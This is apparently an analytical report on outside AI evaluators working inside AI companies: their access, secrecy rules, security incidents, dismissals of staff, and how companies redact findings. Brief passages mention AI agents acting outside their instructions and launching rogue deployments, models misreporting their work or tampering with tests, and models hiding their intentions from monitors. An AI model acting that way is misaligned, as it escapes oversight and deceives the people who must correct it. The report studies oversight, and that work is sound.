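Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase, since hardly any employee of a large AI company can see everything. An engineer who works on the chat product may know nothing about next year's training method. It is more useful to compare evaluators with staff who do the same job, which is roughly the standard Anthropic has set for METR. In practice, the evaluator's initial access is what matters. METR's team at Anthropic starts with roughly the same access as the company's risk staff. Transluce starts with an agreed list and can request additions, but OpenAI decides whether to grant them.

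Limiting evaluators to a list protects trade secrets better than giving them colleague-like access, but it means they miss some findings. If an engineer mentions that a different training run behaved oddly, an evaluator with colleague-like access can look it up that afternoon. An evaluator with a list must request the record and may have to explain the suspicion to the company under investigation. Worse, evaluators can't request a record they don't know exists. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least be able to see some of the gaps.

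### Rules for the people who come in

Reuters reported in October that company observers and a ban on working at two companies at once were under discussion as precautions. Both have drawbacks.

A company observer could stop someone from photographing a screen but would also learn which questions the evaluators were asking. An engineer with doubts about a training run might not voice them in front of a colleague who reports to management. Both effects would appeal to a company that wanted to hide a problem.

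The ban on working at two companies could apply to whole organisations or to individuals. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on organisations would have forced it to choose between them, and companies have few evaluation organisations to choose from. A ban on individuals is more workable, but someone could finish at one company on Friday and start at its rival on Monday without breaking it. A waiting period would prevent that, and OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessments.

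When an organisation serves several rivals, protecting their secrets depends heavily on its internal controls on information. METR faced this problem in its early 2026 pilot, when it held non-public information from four rival companies at once. Its published description of its safeguards, accurate as of 17 February, is the most detailed public account of how an AI evaluator protects its clients' secrets.

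METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level in the name of each document and chat channel so nobody has to remember it. Facts about unreleased models are at the most restricted end. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its answers, and each evaluation gets its own private copy of METR's code. Each unreleased model has an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab".

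Other rules cover leaks that an honest person might not notice. METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model. If they truthfully denied having access to nine models and declined to comment on a tenth, a listener could infer that they had access to the tenth. They also shouldn't say that a certain company has nothing close to some level of ability, since the remark draws on what they know about other companies. Calendar entries can reveal a client's name on the display outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

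METR's technical controls are similar to those of a careful company. Its computers run only approved applications, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Outside experts test its security at least once a year. It has also passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, which checks whether security controls are suitably designed on a given date. The more demanding Type II audit checks whether they worked over a period of months.

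These walls cannot separate everyone. Someone at METR has to compare the companies to write a report about all four, and anyone who supervises two teams may learn both clients' secrets. The measures reduce the number of people in this position, but those few know more than almost anyone else in the industry about how rival companies differ.

### Two security incidents at METR

Within a few months, attackers had found weak spots in METR's systems. On 31 August METR (2026) disclosed two incidents, which it called near-misses, and said it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information in either.

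In March a METR researcher with no sensitive access was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the app switched off its login page without warning, and for several days anyone on the internet could open the control panel. An attacker found it and took an API key, a code that lets software use a paid account. The key worked only for models already on sale to the public. The attacker used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). METR had received the credits free from the model's provider. It was slow to notice the theft because its ordinary experiments also use enormous numbers of tokens, and it had set no spending cap.

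In May, attackers who were probably after access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying the database behind its public website of test transcripts, and a bug would have let an intruder read unpublished results. The database also held some data on sensitive models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem. The attackers had briefly accessed the query tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

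Separating sensitive work from the rest worked in March, because the stolen key gave access only to what a paying customer could use. The May incident is more worrying because the separation itself failed. The data stayed safe partly because a well-meaning stranger found the flaw before a thief did. METR's conclusion that nobody took anything also depends on its logs, although investigators with logs are in a much better position than Nokia was when its licence terms leaked.

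Both weaknesses were in systems the AI companies didn't control, which is an argument for embedding evaluators in the companies. If METR's staff read training records only on Anthropic's laptops, an attacker who breaks into METR's database won't find those records there. This supports Tlaie and Farrell's view that working on the company's premises is the most comprehensive safeguard, at least against hackers. The evaluators' notes and draft reports remain a risk wherever they keep them.

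### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most disputed episode involved employees who talked to evaluators. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine a breach at Hugging Face. The breach was one of several incidents that year in which AI agents acted outside their instructions.

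Forlini (2026) reported conflicting accounts of the dismissals in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

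Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without the policies or the messages.

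Even if the account least favourable to the researchers is true, the episode is weak evidence that evaluators leak. Nobody has publicly accused METR of passing anything to a rival, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. It was unclear how much employees may tell an evaluator their company has invited. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's November protocols have a section on discussions with employees, so the company now has some rules for those discussions.

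The dismissals may still have damaged outside scrutiny. The people who wrote the letter feared that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the case to justify giving auditors less access. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations could get them fired will probably tell evaluators as little as possible, and the evaluators won't know what information they're missing.

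### What employees have taken

The layered argument compares evaluators with a company's own staff, and some employees have stolen secrets. The best-documented AI case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. During that time he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023, about 19 months after they began. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

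Other accusations are closer to ordinary commercial disputes. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. The allegations resemble the case of Anthony Levandowski, who downloaded files from Google's self-driving car project and left for a competitor.

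No comparable case against an external evaluator of AI models has become public. These cases all involve copied files, but employees also often take know-how from one rival to another, usually legally. The careers of the three dismissed researchers show how small the field is. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British institute. An AI company in California can't prevent most such moves. An evaluator who accepts a waiting period therefore takes on a restriction that an engineer working alongside them doesn't have.

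### How little a few months can show

By 5 December 2026, METR's six people had been at Anthropic for just over seven weeks since the announcement, or about 0.8 person-years in total. Suppose that all the embedded teams at both companies had accumulated two person-years, which is probably generous, and that nobody leaked anything. Under the earlier formula for a clean record, with every leak discovered, the chance of seeing none in E person-years falls to 5% when the leak rate r, per person per year, is

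r = 3 / E

With E at 2, r is 1.5, so the clean record is just about compatible with every evaluator leaking three secrets every two years. The true rate is surely far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that. METR's earlier work with unreleased models adds more years, though its staff saw less on those projects.

It would be hard to show that evaluators are no riskier than employees. If a company with 5,000 staff suffers one serious theft a year, its rate is 0.0002 thefts per person per year. Showing with the same confidence that the evaluators' rate is no higher would require 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 person-years without a theft. A hundred evaluators would need 150 years to reach that total, even if the company detected every leak.

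A company can make a decision without knowing the rate so precisely, because it cares about the total risk. Suppose each of six evaluators is ten times as likely to leak as an average employee. Together they add as much risk as 60 more staff, an increase of 1.2% for a company of 5,000. But if only 200 employees can see the training methods that the evaluators see, the same six people raise the risk to those methods by 30%. The scope of access therefore matters more than the number of laptops. Companies and evaluators can also both be right when one calls the added risk serious and the other calls it tiny, because they may have different secrets in mind.

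Evaluators could pose a greater or smaller risk to trade secrets than employees do. Their organisation may also work for the company's rivals, but there are few evaluators, and the company can screen them and record what they open on its machines. Nobody has data on which risk is greater overall.

Near-misses happen much more often than leaks, so they would provide evidence sooner. METR already logs its own. If evaluators and companies both published yearly counts of misdirected files, careless remarks and wrongly granted access, with the number of people covered, the two groups could be usefully compared within a few years. An outside body would have to make sure both sides counted the same way, because an organisation that reports its slips honestly would at first look worse than one that keeps no log.

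## How much evidence is lost when companies can redact findings?

The public may learn nothing new from an evaluation that protects a company's secrets. How much it learns depends largely on whether the company can block or edit the report, and on what the evaluator may say about the gaps. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication. Over the previous year, companies had given up some of their power to block reports but kept broad powers to remove information from them.

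### How publication terms changed

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI reviews and approves testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Testers could use their results for non-commercial research but needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date, and anything the tester learned by using it.

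This rule can keep a finding confidential even after a product launches. For example, a tester might find in June that an early version of a model gives false reports about its own work. If OpenAI launches only a later version in August, the finding stays confidential. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the product may be off the market. OpenAI names three reports that testers published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5, but outsiders can't count the reports that OpenAI turned down or that testers never submitted.

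Anthropic tried something different in 2025, when it asked METR to judge its redactions in public. The company had written a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report as well as the version meant for the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions on four criteria:

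- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small and, on balance, justified. They covered training methods, data filtering, differences between model generations and the state of internal research. The only redacted facts that mattered to METR's own assessment concerned how far the models differed from earlier ones. These included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the computing power needed to reach the same performance with unchanged algorithms. At METR's suggestion, the public version disclosed that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, but the estimate stayed secret.

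METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions, which makes monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers benefited from the correction even though METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

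A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks and leave METR's conclusions alone. In 2026 METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another risk report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic added a private supplement that included some results from its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

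METR had more editorial control in its four-company pilot of February and March 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report*, which the companies saw in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think they could have made one highly resistant to security measures.

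Any company could still keep bad news out by leaving the pilot, without public notice, before approving the release of its information. Suppose ten companies join such a project and five have a serious weakness. If four of those five withdraw, the published report covers six companies, only one of which has the weakness. Readers would think the problem affects one company in six when it affects half of those that joined. METR named four participants, but nobody could tell from that list whether another company had joined and dropped out.

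The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without readers being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how hard it contested redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A list of redactions would not reveal omissions like these, because METR never included the material in the first place.

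Anthropic's October 2026 terms promised METR's embedded team more freedom by giving the company no veto and limiting redactions to certain categories. The benefit depends on how broad those categories are. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a single training technique or nearly everything an evaluator sees at the company.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI addresses the narrower problem of how evaluators may use what staff tell them. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents an engineer's careless remark from appearing in print as fact. But if an engineer says that a model tampered with its own tests during training, and OpenAI neither attests to this nor shows Apollo the records, Apollo can't publish it. In 2025 METR asked to interview Anthropic's staff privately to check the company's written answers, but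 managed to interview only one person before publishing. Under Apollo's terms, evaluators could treat an interview that contradicted the company only as a lead to investigate.

| Arrangement | What the company could block or remove | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, terms published November 2025 | Any publication it had not approved in writing | Whatever OpenAI approved |
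| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Confidential information, through a review before publication | Whether Anthropic's redactions were justified |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself; it could also withdraw silently | Its conclusions, and any redaction it considered highly relevant |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, terms announced October 2026 | Information in certain categories | Its risk assessments, without a company veto |
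| Apollo Research at OpenAI, late 2026 | Staff statements that OpenAI doesn't attest to and Apollo can't establish | Findings it establishes itself |

### What METR could show in November

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published on 5 November, is the fullest example so far of deep access combined with heavy redaction. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and conducted about fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures for computing power and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

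METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Most of the team supported the estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain.

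Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check much less than METR could. The published case for a speed-up rests mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. The published figures therefore support a speed-up, but they are much weaker evidence that the rate roughly doubled.

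A simple calculation shows what a redaction costs the reader. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × strength of published evidence × strength of hidden evidence

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the pace has roughly doubled. The published evidence favours doubling by 2 to 1, and METR thinks the hidden evidence favours it by 5 to 1. Together they raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. A reader who trusts METR can adopt that figure without seeing the hidden evidence, while one who relies only on the published evidence stops at 67%. Another expert might think the hidden evidence favours the opposite view by 2 to 1, which would bring the probability back to 50%, but that expert cannot see it.

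METR's hidden evidence made this kind of disagreement possible. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed to an important gap: METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

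To help readers judge the gaps, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the assessment cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. This improves on the four-company pilot, in which METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant. Readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned, but they can't test METR's estimate using only a description of a training measurement. METR also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

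On 15 October Anthropic limited its redactions to certain categories, yet it had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. An earlier agreement probably governed that assessment, because METR had started the work two months before the announcement. Alternatively, the October categories may be wide enough to cover almost anything non-public. METR's next assessment should make this clearer, because the new arrangement will cover all of it.

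The share of evidence that Anthropic removed is a poor measure of the arrangement. Suppose one evaluator sees ten important facts and publishes eight, while another sees a hundred and publishes forty. The company has redacted 20% of the first report and 60% of the second, but readers of the second learn five times as many important facts. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in the November assessment but would accept the existing ones if it could not be published without them.

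### A claim in public and in private

One comparison from the November work is less flattering to Anthropic. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also had, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

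The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess. It could also be consistent with METR's later estimate, because that estimate covers all causes of faster progress. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. But the sentence would also have been true if the factor had been 1.2. A year of research achieves what used to take a little over 14 months at a factor of 1.2, and nearly two years at 1.97. A reader planning for the effects of AI would want to know which factor was closer to the truth.

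Trade secrets don't explain this omission well. Hearing that the factor is close to two gives a rival some evidence that heavy use of AI in research is paying off, but far less information than the measurements behind the estimate would. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty and kept the measurements private.

METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, but METR still published a judgement that could embarrass the company.

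Something similar had happened in October, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers didn't intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The older terms for that work let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

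Some of the examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the most worrying kind of redaction, because the missing evidence would have made readers less confident in the company. Anthropic may still have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Readers learned from METR's review that some of the withheld evidence was unfavorable to Anthropic, which they could not have worked out from the public report.

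### When a secret is also evidence of risk

Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on scaling up AI responsibly, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Faster rivals would hurt Anthropic commercially, but they could also make AI more dangerous if safety work failed to keep up, so the public might have its own reason to want the details kept secret.

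Evidence about the speed of research can be valuable to rivals and to the public for the same reason. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and two days to run. If AI cuts the programming to 0.2 days, the total falls from 4 days to 2.2, making the research about 1.8 times as fast. If the experiment takes eight days to run, the same help cuts the total from 10 days to 8.2, making it only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the research would be only 2 times as fast in the first case and 1.25 times as fast in the second.

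The running time therefore shows how much further AI could accelerate the company's research. A government needs that figure to estimate how long it has to prepare. A rival would want it to decide whether to spend on more processors or on better programming tools. Redacting the figure protects the company, but the government then has to make its estimate without it.

Redactions can also keep useful safety knowledge from rivals. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal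 capacity, thinks METR came fairly close to this in its report on the Hugging Face incident, though it didn't publish its prompts or code.

Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some information to protect intellectual property. Her argument is strongest where experts don't yet agree on how to interpret the evidence, as with the risk of losing control of AI. Readers can rely on an accountant's opinion because accountants share detailed standards, but AI evaluators have no comparable standards for judging how fast a company's research is accelerating or whether its monitoring is good enough.

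Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to care how readers would interpret evidence that it was speeding up AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. Its chief executive had called for slower AI development in September, while METR was still working at the company. This doesn't show that any redaction was improper, but it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to check the redactions.

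### Remedies for disputed redactions

The easiest remedy is to mark every redaction where it occurs and describe what is missing. Anthropic marked each one in its 2025 report, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be sure that the company hadn't secretly changed other passages. METR's November table did the same for evidence that never appeared in the text. Marking works well against hidden edits, but it doesn't discourage a company from redacting too much, because a redaction has few consequences for the company if nobody with authority can ask what was removed.

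Evaluators can put some pressure on companies by judging whether each redaction was justified. They have already seen the information, so nobody else needs to learn the secret. METR did this in 2025 and mostly sided with Anthropic. In November 2026 it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. A standard rating would be more informative. For example, the evaluator could report that it considered eight redactions justified and three excessive, and that one of the three affected its main conclusion. Readers would have less reason to trust these judgments if the evaluator had to stay on good terms with the company to be invited back, which METR admitted was a consideration in its early 2026 pilot. An evaluator may also underestimate what a small technical detail is worth to a rival.

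A company could also show the hidden evidence to a second evaluator, who would reach a conclusion before reading the first evaluator's report. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust a judgement they couldn't check. If they disagreed, the size of the disagreement would be useful to know, and they could publish it without revealing the evidence. But a second evaluator would double the number of outsiders who know the secret, and few organisations can do this work.

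Governments are another possible audience. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give METR's unredacted assessment to the British parliamentary committee that had asked for it. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". In the United States, Mowshowitz suggested that Congress seek the full report and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

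Byrne has a good answer to Anthropic's argument that public disclosure could help other developers. A confidential copy wouldn't help them unless it leaked, and it wouldn't end the secret's legal protection. But the company could reasonably doubt that the copy would stay confidential. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. A technical agency with strict secrecy rules may be safer than a committee of politicians, and its staff are more likely to understand a table of training measurements. But politicians can question executives in public and change the law.

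An unredacted copy also won't help the public unless the government can act on it or describe it. If a ministry reads the hidden evidence and announces only that it agrees with METR, the public has two judgements to trust instead of one. The second judgement is still useful, especially if the ministry has its own experts and doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

A neutral adjudicator could help evaluators publish more of the evidence. Casper and colleagues proposed one for disputes over access, and the same person could settle disputes over publication. The evaluator would explain why readers need a passage, the company would explain how it would help a rival, and the adjudicator would look for a version that meets both needs. In the example of the slow experiments, the evaluator might publish that instant programming would at most double the pace of research, without giving the number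 of days. The evaluator could report growth in computing power as a ratio, which would show the trend without revealing how many processors the company has. A rival that knew the starting figure could still calculate the later one, so the adjudicator would have to know what was already public.

The adjudicator could also put an expiry date on a redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter already asks for redactions to be temporary. Faster AI progress strengthens the case for this, because trade secrets lose their value sooner. If progress doubled in speed, a training method that would have given a company a year's advantage might give it only six months. But the public also needs the evidence sooner when progress is fast, and a measurement released after six months may describe models the company has already replaced. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for checking an evaluator's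 past judgement than for giving timely warnings.

Such a body would need people who understand how companies train AI models and don't work for a rival, and companies would have to agree in advance to accept its rulings. It would also need to rule quickly. METR published its November assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended, so even a ruling that took two weeks would have held up the findings. The evaluator could avoid the delay by publishing on time with the disputed passages blacked out, then restoring them if the adjudicator ruled in its favour.
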